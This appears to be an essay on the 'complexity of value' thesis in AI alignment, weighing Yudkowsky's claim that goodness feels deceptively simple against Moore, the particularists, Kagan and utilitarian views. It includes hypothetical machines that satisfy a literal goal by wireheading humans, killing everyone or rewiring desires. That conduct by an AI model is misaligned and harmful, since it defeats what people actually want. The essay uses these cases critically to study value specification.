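# Why moral concepts feel simple to introspection despite hidden complexity

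## The claim that goodness feels simpler than it is

People often judge an act wrong, or a future good, as soon as they picture it. Such a judgment is called a moral intuition, and the person making it is unaware of the steps that led to it. The goodness or wrongness seems like a single, simple quality, much as redness seems to be a simple quality of an apple. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has proposed that this feeling is misleading because the brain does intricate processing and only the result reaches consciousness. People therefore think their values are easier to spell out than they are, in his view. That would be a serious mistake for anyone who wants a machine to bring about good outcomes, since they would have to convey what "good" covers.

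Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, a wiki entry last updated in April 2016, imagines someone trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to a machine. The machine first proposes a universe full of tiny Q-learning algorithms (simple programs that learn which actions earn reward), all receiving high rewards. The person explains further and gives several sets of labelled examples. The machine then proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre and, after more explanation, a human in a holodeck, the perfect simulated environment of *Star Trek*. So the person talks about believing what is true and wanting relationships with real people instead of hallucinated ones. The machine asks what makes a human relationship a good one to be happy about.

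The questions continue because each answer brings in something the person wanted that did not follow from anything they had said before. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody could write the rule for worthwhile happiness by hand, any more than they could write a formal rule for recognising pictures of cats. But neural networks learned to recognise cats from labelled photographs without anyone writing the rule, so the comparison also suggests that a machine might learn what worthwhile happiness is from examples. Yudkowsky calls the dialogue "a very bad example" that may still give the right intuition. The caution is fair, because he scripted the machine's mistakes and they are no evidence about how a real system would behave. Readers can still check their own reaction to the dialogue. The wire in the brain is obviously wrong, but few people who set out to define happiness would have thought to exclude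 it.

Yudkowsky's *Underestimating complexity of value because goodness feels like a simple property* (June 2016) suggests why people expect it to be easy to tell a machine what is good. He proposes that brains compute how good an outcome is and present the result as a fairly simple quantity, a position on a single dimension. It then feels like a simple fact that a universe of tiny reward-collecting programs is a bad version of happiness, and people feel they should be able to shout at the machine to produce the high-value kind. Or they expect the machine to learn the difference from a few examples, as it would learn to tell red objects from blue ones. Yudkowsky writes that the real boundary between good and bad versions of a thing is far more "wiggly", and a learner would need many more examples to trace it.

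The entry is one paragraph long and cites no experiments. It offers its explanation as "one potential reason", which is about the right strength. It describes a limit of introspection, which means learning about one's own mental states or processes from the first-person view. A person may be right that a verdict feels simple and still learn nothing through introspection about the process that produced it.

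The comparison with colour needs some care because redness is also the product of a long computation. As Yudkowsky (2008) notes in *The Meaning of Right*, the eye receives a mixture of wavelengths, and the brain corrects for the surrounding light to extract one summary colour. Red feels simple and is easy to teach. If the proposal is correct, goodness feels equally simple but is hard to teach, so we cannot tell from the feeling which kind of boundary a concept has.

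### Two theses that can come apart

Complexity of value is the thesis that no short rule or description captures what people value. The underestimation claim is that people believe their values are easier to specify than they really are. Specifying a value here means stating it explicitly enough for a machine to act on it without asking a human.

Values might be enormously complicated and everybody might know it, in which case complexity of value would be true and the underestimation claim false. Conversely, a two-line principle might generate every sound moral verdict, and people might still underestimate the difficulty of finding it, because even a short principle can take a long time to find. The philosopher Toby Ord defended the idea that value might be simple in a comment on Wei Dai's 2010 post, *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*. Ord argued that simple values go naturally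 with moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, and that more philosophers accept realism than reject it.

Even if people do underestimate how complex goodness is, the reason remains open. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, an older wiki page from the online community where Yudkowsky published much of this work, attributes the error to a different mistake. People find the goal of making paperclips so stupid that they assume any sufficiently intelligent machine would reject it, forgetting that the judgment "stupid" comes from their own brains. People who reason this way underrate the work of giving a machine good values because they expect it to supply them unprompted, and they can make this mistake whether or not goodness feels simple to them.

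Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) gives an everyday example of the underestimation claim. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, says that anyone on the street would answer "collision avoidance" if asked what they want from a self-driving car. But very safe cars drive too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick, so people turn out to want much more than collision avoidance. The example is persuasive but is weak evidence. Sadigh is guessing what people would say, and someone who answers a casual question with the most important item may not believe it is the only one. A proper test would ask people how hard it is to write a full list of what they want, then have them write it.

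### What it means for values to be complex

Complexity of value uses a measure from computer science. The algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, of a string *w*, written *K*(*w*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *w* when given no input. Kun (2012), in *The Complexity of Things*, introduces the idea with two strings of fifty binary digits. One repeats "10" twenty-five times. The other begins 000111010010 and shows no visible pattern. Fifty tosses of a fair coin would produce either with the same probability, 2⁻⁵⁰, yet a child can tell which looks random. Program length captures this difference, because a program for the repeating string only has to contain the pair "10" and the number of repetitions, whereas for a truly random string there is usually nothing better than a program that contains the whole string. If both strings ran to a million digits, the first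 program would grow by a few characters and the second by roughly a million bits.

A program can encode a function that assigns a value to every possible outcome, so one can ask how short a program could be and still rank outcomes as a person would. Yudkowsky's answer in *Complexity of value* has three parts, each of which needs its own argument.

Intrinsic complexity means that human values consist of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. Yudkowsky's main evidence is the moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake. It includes life and health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship and love, a just distribution of goods, power and achievement, freedom, peace, adventure, and a good reputation. Some of these might only be means to others; perhaps people want freedom because it makes them happy. Yudkowsky answers this objection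 by imagining a very powerful agent that wants only happiness. Such an agent would have better options than granting freedom, such as building a large number of brains and setting each to maximum happiness. Anyone who recoils from that result seems to value freedom for itself.

This is a good argument against easy reductions, although it relies on the same quick judgments whose reliability is in question. It also proves nothing about morality in the narrow sense. The older LessWrong page concedes that perhaps not all values are morally relevant, and that the relevant ones might form a manageable subset.

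Incompressibility is the claim that attempts to reduce the list to one simple principle will fail, as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure failed. Yudkowsky supports it with a counting argument. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so most long strings have no short program that produces them. He puts the share of 1,000-byte strings that can be compressed to 990 bytes at fewer than 1 in 1,024. This is correct, but the share is much smaller than that, below 1 in 10²³, because ten bytes are 80 bits. However, the calculation applies to strings drawn at random, which human values were not, and science has found short laws behind many phenomena that once looked too varied to have any. In *Superintelligence 20*, a session of an online reading group, one participant replied that physics may be simple but history, geography and zoology are complex, and morality could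 be like those. The counting argument does little more than put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a simple principle.

Fragility is the claim that a description with a small error loses most of the value. An AI given 950 of the 1,000 bytes that define worthwhile happiness might create none of the value instead of 95% of it, for instance if the missing bytes required a conscious observer to live the happy life. LessWrong's older page compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit telephone number correctly, which does not reach someone 90% similar to your friend. But a telephone number is about as fragile as a description can be. A photograph that has lost a twentieth of its pixels is still recognisable, and the definition of algorithmic complexity does not determine whether human values are more like the telephone number or the photograph.

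Dai gives a reason to think some omissions would be harmless. With the resources of a galaxy, people may be able to satisfy most of their values fully, so that more resources would help with only a few. A machine built to pursue those few might deliver almost everything people want. Dai adds the condition that overall value must be the sum of the separate values. If the values multiply instead, omitting one can matter even though it needs few resources. Consciousness looks like such a case, because pleasure that nobody feels is worth nothing, however much of it there is.

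Yudkowsky counts the thesis as true if developers, using viable and acceptable methods, have no reliably knowable way to give an AI simple goals that achieve enough of the possible value. He uses this condition rather than the broader "the shortest program is long" because the definition of *K* ignores running time. A Turing machine (an elementary model of a computer) with only a hundred states might pick out human values by re-running entire evolutionary histories until it found a species like ours. That program would be short, but it would need an absurd amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent races.

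None of this rules out an AI learning human values. In the discussion under *complexity of value*, Yudkowsky explains that the thesis is about goals that a programmer writes down directly. An AI that learned human values from labelled data, and asked when it found an ambiguity, would be a "meta" solution, which the thesis doesn't cover. Arbital's *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* distinguishes the complexity of the values from that of the smallest program that would get an advanced AI to learn them. That program could be fairly simple even if the values are extremely complex.

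### Earlier versions of the claim

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, warned in 1984, before this vocabulary existed, that people overrate their grasp of their own wishes. In a passage quoted in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012), he argues that people's goals are themselves ambiguous, so it is "too-simplistic" to think that one knows what one would like to happen and merely can't express it clearly. This goes further than Yudkowsky does, because if Minsky was right, the brain may contain no finished description of those goals for anyone to copy out.

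Yudkowsky's treatment began with a story. In November 2007 Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, described an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that makes a specified outcome happen. Its user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device accepts no English, so the user identifies her from a photograph and asks for her distance from the centre of the building to increase. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Every ban blocks one disaster and leaves the others open, and besides her survival the user cares about burns, trauma and the family dog. (In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note insisting that the story concerns the length of the description, against readers who took it as a forecast of what AI could not understand.)

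*The Meaning of Right*, from July 2008, already contains the psychological half of the proposal. It uses "good" to stand for an enormous computation that covers happiness, survival, justice, individuality and much else. Nobody can write this computation down, partly because the people who use it don't know it. When someone is asked why happiness is good, they in effect check happiness against a list that includes happiness. They do this so quickly that there hardly seems to be anything to explain.

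Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, both then at MIRI, brought the two theses together in 2012. They imagine a Golem Genie with unlimited power that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles it is given, literally and throughout the universe. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can enjoy an endless loop of bliss. If told to minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy human desires, it may rewire people to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm then cite psychology to argue that people have poor access to their own desires and to the causes of their moral judgments. Some of these findings, such as the claim that a smell too faint to notice affects moral judgments, come from a period when psychology often relied on small and fragile studies, and they deserve little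 weight now. The overall argument has lasted better. Because values are intricate and people cannot see that intricacy in their own values, a specification of them will leave things out.

### Four abilities

"Knowing what one values" can mean several things, and the burning building helps to pull them apart.

Recognising that an outcome is good or bad is a different skill from giving a reason, and an easier one. Anybody who watches the explosion knows that the user didn't want this. Asked why it was bad, the user would say that the mother is dead, which is an excellent reason in this case but leaves out everything else the user cares about. People can also sincerely give a reason that doesn't describe what produced their judgment, which psychologists call confabulation.

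Predicting one's own verdicts means saying how one would judge a case before meeting it. Yudkowsky writes of the wish that "You cannot predict, in advance, which of your values will be needed", which conflates predicting a verdict on a case with thinking of the case. If someone had described the explosion and asked for a verdict, the user would have predicted it correctly. The wish went wrong because the user never thought of the explosion. People might be excellent at predicting their reactions to cases they are given and still be bad at coming up with the cases themselves.

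A specification has to cover cases nobody listed, in terms a machine can use. Bostrom (2014) points out in *Superintelligence* that defining happiness as the enjoyment of the potentialities of human nature only swaps one set of human concepts for another, while a definition in code must end in mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. Even then, getting an AI to adopt the formal description as its motive is a further problem, as the discussion in *Superintelligence 20* makes clear. That problem is one of engineering, so failing to solve it would be little evidence of how well people know themselves.

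A person can be good at one of these abilities and bad at another. A wine drinker may be able to predict which bottle she will like without knowing why, so an experiment in which people fail to justify their verdicts does not show that they would fail to predict them. The underestimation claim concerns specification in particular. If Yudkowsky's explanation is correct, people recognize goodness effortlessly and infer from this that it would be easy to specify.

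The distinction matters for learning from human feedback, now a standard way to train AI systems, because people usually only have to recognise the better of two outputs, without stating a reason or writing a rule. Developers train a reward model on many such choices, and it gives each new output a single score, which guides the AI's training. Yudkowsky worries that the labelled data in any such method may not contain the distinctions that would reveal every part of what people value, and that leaving even 50 of the 1,000 bytes ambiguous could be very bad. People who never see two outputs that require a choice between happiness and truth have no chance to show which they would choose, even if they would recognise the better one quickly.

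## Philosophical arguments about whether goodness is simple

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued that goodness is as simple as it feels. The first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, compares "good" with "yellow", which nobody can explain to a person who has never seen it. A horse can be defined because it has parts, such as legs, a heart and a liver, and a definition can list them and say how they fit together. One can even define an imaginary creature, the chimaera, by describing how pieces of a lioness, a goat and a snake make up its body. But this process must end at notions that have no parts, and Moore thought that good was one of these.

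Moore argued that physics cannot define yellow, because the light waves that make people see yellow are not what they mean by the word. He thought philosophers make a similar mistake when they define good as pleasure, or as whatever people desire, and he named this mistake the naturalistic fallacy. Even if everything good is also pleasant, "good" does not mean "pleasant".

### The open question

Moore tested a fairly sophisticated definition of "good" as "what we desire to desire". If this definition is right, then to think that A is good is just to think that we desire to desire A. But we can also sensibly ask whether it is good to desire to desire A, and we are then asking the same thing about the desire that we asked about A in "Is A good?" Under the definition, this new question becomes whether we desire to desire to desire to desire A. Nobody who wonders whether a desire is good has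 anything so convoluted in mind. Moore concluded that "good" and "what we desire to desire" are two notions, even if they turn out to apply to exactly the same things.

Moore thought that every other definition of "good" would fail in the same way. A person who asks whether pleasure is good is not asking whether pleasure is pleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* points out that the test works equally well on "right", because one can grant that an act maximises pleasure and still ask whether it is right. Moore saw only three possibilities: "good" stands for something simple, for something with parts, or for nothing. He concluded that it stands for something simple, because the open question rules out each proposed set of parts, and the word must stand for something if everybody understands the question.

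Moore's claim that goodness is simple is compatible with complexity of value, because he distinguished goodness, the property, from "the good", meaning everything that has the property. He believed that one could define the good, and that the definition might be very short, for instance that intelligence is good and nothing else is. It might also be very long. Anyone who writes down values for a machine needs a description of the good, and knowing that goodness is simple doesn't help them write it.

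Moore also drew almost the opposite lesson from the one Yudkowsky expects people to draw. He thought that goodness is simple, but that it is still hard to say what is good. As far as the meaning of the word goes, anything might be good, and Moore thought that people who realise this will look more carefully before they adopt a principle.

### Why reflection can miss the parts

Moore wanted readers to settle whether goodness is simple "by inspection", meaning by attending to what is before their minds when they ask whether something is good. This introspective test works only if people who understand a concept can see all of its parts.

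The paradox of analysis gives a reason to doubt that they can. A correct analysis of a notion has to mean the same as the notion. It would then seem to tell a person who already grasps the notion nothing new, like the statement that a brother is a brother. So any analysis worth having will leave room for doubt at first, and if room for doubt were enough to refute an analysis, no informative analysis of anything could be correct. Mathematics has a good example. People had an idea of a continuous curve long before the nineteenth century, when mathematicians defined a function *f* as continuous at *a* if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*a*)| < ε whenever |*x* − *a*| < δ. A student who knows perfectly well what an unbroken curve looks like can read this and sensibly ask whether every function that satisfies it is really continuous. (One might object that the mathematicians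 replaced the old idea instead of analysing it. But then the same might happen to "good".)

Another reply grants Moore that the notions are distinct but holds that two notions can pick out one property. Before modern chemistry, no amount of attention to the idea of water would have revealed hydrogen in it, and whether water was H₂O would have been an open question, even though water is H₂O. Similarly, "good" might pick out the same property as some long description of natural facts. *The Projectability Challenge to Moral Naturalism* (Cuneo and Reisner, 2019) describes the assumption that stands in the way of this reply, which is that the structure of our concepts matches the structure of the things they refer to. Moore's own example counts against this assumption, because a child can recognise horses for years without knowing that they have livers.

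The comparison with water has critics too. *Good on Twin Earth* traces a well-known objection to Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who in the early 1990s imagined a second planet much like ours. If the clear liquid in its lakes had a different chemical make-up, its inhabitants' word "water" would refer to a different substance from ours. But suppose our use of "good" responds to one set of natural properties and theirs to another. A visitor from Earth would think the inhabitants disagreed with us about what is good, not that they were talking about something else. Moral words may therefore not get their reference the way "water" does. This is a serious problem for one theory of moral language, but it gives no reason to think that the things people call good share a simple pattern.

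Moore's observation is thus poor evidence about whether goodness is simple. People who reflect on goodness will find no parts in it if it has none, but they will also find none if the brain computes something complex and only the result is available to introspection.

### Moral judgment without rules

Unlike Moore, who began with the concept of goodness, another tradition begins with particular cases and finds them too varied for any rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) traces this tradition to Aristotle, who held that moral generalisations are true only for the most part and that judgment depends on perception. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that people who know what to do on some occasion do not know it by applying universal principles. He describes such a person as "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive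 way".

In later work quoted in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012), McDowell argues that however many examples of a moral word one lists, there may be no way to group exactly those examples together in non-moral terms. Philosophers call this shapelessness. Cuneo and Reisner show the idea's appeal with a list that includes killing for sport, cheating on a tax form, and snubbing people for their looks. It is hard to name anything that these acts share, and that permissible acts lack, without using a word like "wrong".

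Jonathan Dancy, the most radical of the moral particularists (philosophers who deny that morality depends on principles), argued that any feature that favours one act might count for nothing, or count against, in another. He called this holism about reasons, and supported it with examples such as humour. A remark's humour is usually a reason to make it, but if the remark is also cruel, the humour may be no reason at all, or even a reason against making it. The humour may count only if the audience is appreciative, and it can count for more when the mood is unduly sombre.

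The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that holism is compatible with moral rules, because the effects of context may themselves follow rules. For example, when a staircase light has one switch on each floor, whether "up" on the lower switch turns the light on or off depends entirely on the position of the upper switch, yet one sentence can fully describe the circuit. Kant's ethics may have this form, since on one reading happiness counts in an act's favour only when the act is consistent with the moral law.

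Particularism also differs from complexity of value in what would refute it. A brain is finite, so some finite program would reproduce all of one person's verdicts, if only by simulating the person. Particularists can accept this, because they and their opponents generally agree that a huge catalogue linking natural facts to moral ones is not a moral principle. It explains nothing and includes much that is irrelevant. But such a catalogue would satisfy someone who had to specify values for a machine, provided that it was correct and that they could write it down, so only its length would matter to them.

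### Fixed weights and Kagan's objection

A natural first attempt at a moral formula adds up considerations. List the features an act can have, set *x*ᵢ = 1 if the act has feature *i* and 0 if it does not, and give each feature a fixed weight *w*ᵢ. The act's score is then

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

If two acts differ in one feature only, their scores differ by exactly that feature's weight, whatever else is true of them.

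The philosopher James Rachels relied on this in a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones comes into the bathroom with the same plan, finds that his cousin has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels judged Smith no worse than Jones. He inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, which means that killing would add nothing in the formula.

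Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacked the inference. He objected, among other things, that an equally well-matched pair of cases can give the opposite result (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Suppose a lorry driver sees a stranger lying in the road and drives over him, because swerving would ruin a valuable load. Another driver sees a stranger bleeding at the roadside and doesn't stop, because the delay would ruin a load worth just as much. Neither driver wants anybody dead, and most people would think the first far worse. By Rachels's method, killing has a large weight in this pair, but it had none in his own. Either one of the verdicts is mistaken or moral features do not have fixed weights that add up. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, read Kagan as claiming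 both that a sum of weights cannot always give an act's moral status and that the weight of one feature can depend on others. Researchers call this dependence an interaction, and later experiments have looked for interactions in people's choices.

If both verdicts are right, the additive formula is wrong, but the correct one need not be long. The one-line rule "an act is gravely wrong if the agent kills the victim or wants the victim dead" fits the cases of Smith, Jones and both drivers. The formula grows with the number of interactions it has to include. For ten features, an additive formula needs ten weights. Giving each pair its own weight would add 45, and if every combination could matter in its own way, the formula would need 1,023 in total. With twenty features, it would need more than a million. Kagan's argument shows that moral judgment could be this complicated but doesn't establish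 how complicated it actually is.

Defenders of addition can also make the sums come out right by changing the list of features, for example by counting "killing by someone who did not already want the victim dead" as a single feature with its own fixed weight. This moves the complexity from the formula into the list. Brown (2020) argues in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that additivity is significant only where wholes and their parts can exist independently of one another, which is not obviously true of the features of a single act. Moore thought goodness was simple but rejected additivity, since he held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts.

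### Does a learnable pattern have to be short?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, a chapter first published in 2000. They begin with an example in which our verdict on an act changes as facts are added to its description. We think the act is wrong because it breaks a promise. Then we learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and we think it is right, until we learn that many more people died as a result.

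According to Tsu, the main argument of Jackson, Pettit and Smith starts from how people learn the word "wrong". They learn it from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to cases they have never met. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the best explanation is that the examples share a pattern, which learners pick up. The pattern might be a disjunction. For example, perhaps no one feature belongs to every game, but every game has at least one feature from a certain set. The three also allow that the pattern could be enormously complex.

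Jay Garfield objected that people with limited minds could learn the pattern only if it were short and clear. Somebody should have stated such a pattern by now, but nobody has done so even for "game". The objection matters well beyond the dispute about particularism because, if it is sound, the part of morality that people learn must be simple.

This argument probably isn't sound. A verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong" carries at most one bit, so *N* verdicts can pick out one rule from among at most 2ᴺ. A child who heard twenty verdicts a day for eighteen years would hear 131,400, enough in principle to specify a rule about 16,000 bytes long. Many verdicts would repeat what the child already knew, which lowers the figure, but stories and explanations carry more than one bit each, which raises it. Yudkowsky's illustration of worthwhile happiness needed only 1,000 bytes. Language is an even better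 counterexample. Reference grammars of English run to more than a thousand pages, yet native speakers who have never read one can immediately tell that a sentence is wrong, usually without being able to say which rule it breaks.

Garfield's objection has force against the idea that people learn a long pattern from a few examples with no head start. Cuneo and Reisner raise the related objection that Jackson, Pettit and Smith rely on patterns an ideal observer would notice, which does not explain how ordinary people manage. McDowell answered that competent speakers share a form of life, including a sense of what is funny, what is outrageous and which things are alike. Tsu illustrates this with a grown man who dances in colourful clothes for his aged parents. A Chinese observer may see filial piety, while an outsider who has watched the same dance several times may have no idea why the term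 applies. McDowell meant the shared form of life as an alternative to a pattern in the acts themselves. It can also explain how people learn a long pattern quickly, because they already have reactions without which they would need far more examples.

None of this is special to morality. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* argues that general factors, not specific to evaluation, explain why no non-evaluative description seems to fully capture an evaluative word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes that philosophers have also spent lifetimes trying to define knowledge, truth and probability. Philosophers' failure to define goodness is therefore only modest evidence that goodness is unusually complex.

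### The case for simple value

Hedonistic utilitarians think there is a short principle after all. In their view, only happiness is good in itself, only suffering is bad in itself, and the right act is the one that leaves the greatest balance of happiness over suffering. They know this conflicts with many people's judgments about particular cases, and they explain the conflict in two ways.

One way to defend the view that goodness is simple is to separate the standard that makes acts right from the advice people should follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the stock market, where "buy low and sell high" defines success but is hopeless as a guide to investing. "Have a diversified portfolio" is much more useful. Everyday morality, with its promises, loyalties and exceptions, could be a large collection of useful advice for people who cannot calculate consequences.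 Moral life would then really be intricate, but the underlying value would still be simple.

The other is to say that the judgments are mistaken. Unger (1996), in *Living High and Letting Die*, considers a motorist who leaves an injured man by the road because his blood would ruin the car's expensive upholstery. Most people condemn the motorist. They are much more lenient towards someone who throws away a charity's letter, although a hundred-dollar donation would have kept about thirty children alive. Unger calls the view that both reactions reflect our real moral values Preservationism. He defends the opposite view, Liberationism, on which many such reactions come from distorting influences, such as how conspicuous the victim's need is. Norcross (2008) similarly criticises Frances Kamm, a philosopher who builds intricate principles about permissible harm, for placing great weight on judgments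 about cases. A utilitarian can likewise answer Kagan that Rachels was right about the cousins, that the common verdict on the lorry drivers is an error, and that killing has no weight of its own in either pair.

This is a reasonable way to treat moral judgments. Scientists discard readings from faulty instruments, and a theory that had to fit every reading would be needlessly complicated. But utilitarians also need some moral judgments, including that happiness is good. They need a reason, other than consistency with their own principle, to trust that judgment while dismissing the equally firm judgment that a lifetime of happy delusion is not worth having.

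The short principle also leaves many details open, such as whether running two identical copies of a happy mind produces twice the happiness, or whether a program that stores its pleasure as a number has a life ten times better when that number is ten times larger. Utilitarians must also choose between total and average happiness, and decide how to compare worlds that contain infinitely many people. Utilitarians who answer these questions differently would favor very different futures. Optimists reply, fairly, that philosophers had little reason to work on such details until recently and that brain science may help to identify pleasure, but nobody yet has a version of the principle precise enough to program.

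Even if hedonism were true, complexity of value could still be true as a thesis about what humans value, because most people would still mistakenly value friendship and knowledge for their own sake. Hedonism would refute the thesis only if "what humans value" meant what they would value after correcting their mistakes.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers, without assuming hedonism, agree that present desires are complicated but ask why the values people would endorse on reflection must be complicated too. By reflection they mean adjusting principles and particular judgments to each other until the whole set is stable, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Much of what looks like value may then turn out to be mere behaviour. In their example of boredom, a person dislikes the thought of a future in which everyone enjoys the same thing for ever, traces the dislike to a wish for challenge,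 and then traces that to a wish to look like someone who enjoys challenges. The person may then see no reason to keep the dislike. On this view a desire needs a positive reason before it counts as a value, and someone who starts with a strong sense that values should be simple could end up with simple ones without making a mistake.

Defenders of complexity answer with a version of the counting argument. Few of the goal systems a mind could have are simple, and humans were not designed around an explicit goal, so nothing would have selected a simple one for them. Expecting a simple result is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner and form a grid.

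The reply is a strong argument against the idea that human motivation is already simple underneath, but a weaker one against the idea that reflection could simplify it. Reflection has a direction, so it could produce order that would not arise by chance, as freezing does in water. People who reflect look for unity and drop what they cannot justify, and some of the brain's complexity, such as exactly how easily a person gets hooked on gambling, is clearly irrelevant to what they value. But some values seem to resist simplification, because someone who cares about variety or about their family will count the loss of that concern as a reason to stop simplifying. Reflection may therefore lead some people to simple values and not others, depending on the values they start with.

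If the true moral principle is short but unknown, nobody can write it into a machine, and people could give the machine only their present, complicated doubts. But decades of work might find a short principle if one exists, so searching for it would make more sense in that case than if complexity of value is true.

### What argument alone can settle

Whether wrong acts share a pattern describable in non-moral terms is a separate question from what "wrong" means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that theorising about concepts alone cannot answer it. Answering it would require collecting verdicts on many cases and finding how short a rule can reproduce them. Those data alone would not settle whether value is complex. A utilitarian and a particularist could accept the same data but disagree about which verdicts are errors, and the length of the rule would depend on which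 verdicts were discarded.

Philosophical argument can offer less support for the underestimation claim. Moore took his failure to find parts in goodness as proof that it had none, which shows that one step towards the supposed mistake is tempting. Only evidence about other people can show whether they go further than Moore and expect the good to be easy to describe.

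## How a complex process could produce a simple feeling

Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't specify what kind of computation the brain performs. Psychologists and philosophers have described at least five processes that could produce a verdict that feels simple. Most of them explain only half of the underestimation claim, because a verdict can feel simple without anyone concluding that the rule behind it is short. A credit score, for example, is a single number, but few borrowers assume that the bank's formula is short.

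### A toy scoring rule

Suppose that a mind judges acts by three yes-or-no features. *H* is 1 if the act injures somebody and 0 if it doesn't. *C* is 1 if the person affected consented, and *I* is 1 if the agent acted on purpose. The mind scores each act by the rule

score = −4*H* + 4*HC* − 2*HI*(1 − *C*).

An injury costs four points. Consent gives the four points back, and intent takes away two more, but only if the injured person did not consent. Surgery on a willing patient has all three features and scores −4 + 4 − 0 = 0. An accident that injures a bystander scores −4, and an assault scores −4 − 2 = −6. (As a theory of morality this is hopeless, since an attempted murder that injures nobody scores 0.)

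Now suppose that this person feels only the score. She finds the assault worse than the accident and has no objection to the surgery. She cannot work out the rule from these reactions, because a different rule, the weighted sum −4*H* + 6*C* − 2*I*, gives each act the same score as the actual rule, though the two differ on other cases.

| Act | *H* | *C* | *I* | Toy rule | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
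| Surgery on a willing patient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accident that injures a bystander | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Assault | 1 | 0 | 1 | −6 | −6 |
| Brushing against a stranger by accident | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Injuring an opponent by accident in a rugby match | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Waving at a stranger | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Shaking an offered hand | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Brushing against a dance partner by accident | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

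The additive rule implies that waving at strangers is wrong and that a rugby injury is better than no injury. These mistakes are obvious, but only to someone who thinks of waving and rugby. If the person attends only to whether an act is wrong, not how wrong it is, she has even less information to work with. The rule "wrong if it injures someone without consent" fits all eight acts without mentioning intent.

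The rules a mind might use differ enormously in length, as the count of weights for Kagan's argument showed. For *n* yes-or-no features, they range from *n* weights to a full table of 2ⁿ verdicts, with the toy rule somewhere in between. But the person feels only one score per act, so with thirty features the feeling would be the same whether her mind used thirty weights or a table of about a billion entries.

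### Many features, one feeling

Emotion is an obvious candidate for the single score. In *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) proposed the social intuitionist model, in which quick intuitions cause most moral judgments and reasoning comes afterwards. An intuition in his sense includes a feeling of good or bad. When people reason, they are conscious of at least a few of the steps.

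Four of the model's six links describe the ordinary case. An event triggers an intuition, which becomes the judgment. The person then looks for arguments that support it. Those arguments may trigger new intuitions in a listener, and friends also influence each other's judgments without arguing. The other two links, which Haidt thought were rarer, allow for private thought. A person may override a weak intuition by reasoning, or imagine someone else's position and have a new intuition that competes with the old one.

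Haidt's evidence includes interviews that he, Koller and Dias held with Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most people said that nobody was hurt, but they usually called the acts wrong anyway. Their answers about how much watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their answers about harm did. This is only a correlation, and people might be bothered by an act because they judge it wrong. Haidt makes the same kind of objection to rival researchers who treated people's stated beliefs about harm as the cause of their judgments. He also acknowledges that much of his evidence comes from outside morality, and he offers the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact.

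The model explains why people are unaware of the steps behind a verdict, but not how many steps there are. A flash of revulsion might sum up dozens of features, or it might be a response to the single word "incest". Cordelia Fine argued in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* that a judgment that is now automatic may have begun as deliberate reasoning and become a habit.

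The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people use such feelings to evaluate complicated things. In their account, known as affect as information, a person asks herself how she feels about a thing and takes the answer as a fact about it. In a telephone survey they published in 1983, people said they were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, unless the interviewer had first mentioned the weather. Much larger surveys have since found little or no effect of weather on satisfaction, so the study is more useful as an illustration of the idea than as evidence for it. If the idea is right, people should sometimes mistake the source of a feeling. In the toy example, a person with a score of −6 would know that something was badly wrong but could not tell from the feeling how much of it was due to intent.

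### Does the brain put value on one scale?

Researchers have also looked for the single quantity in the brain. Many neuroeconomists, who study how brains make choices, think that the brain converts the values of food, money, praise and much else into a "common currency" so that it can compare them. Much of their evidence comes from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, where activity rises and falls with the value a person places on an option.

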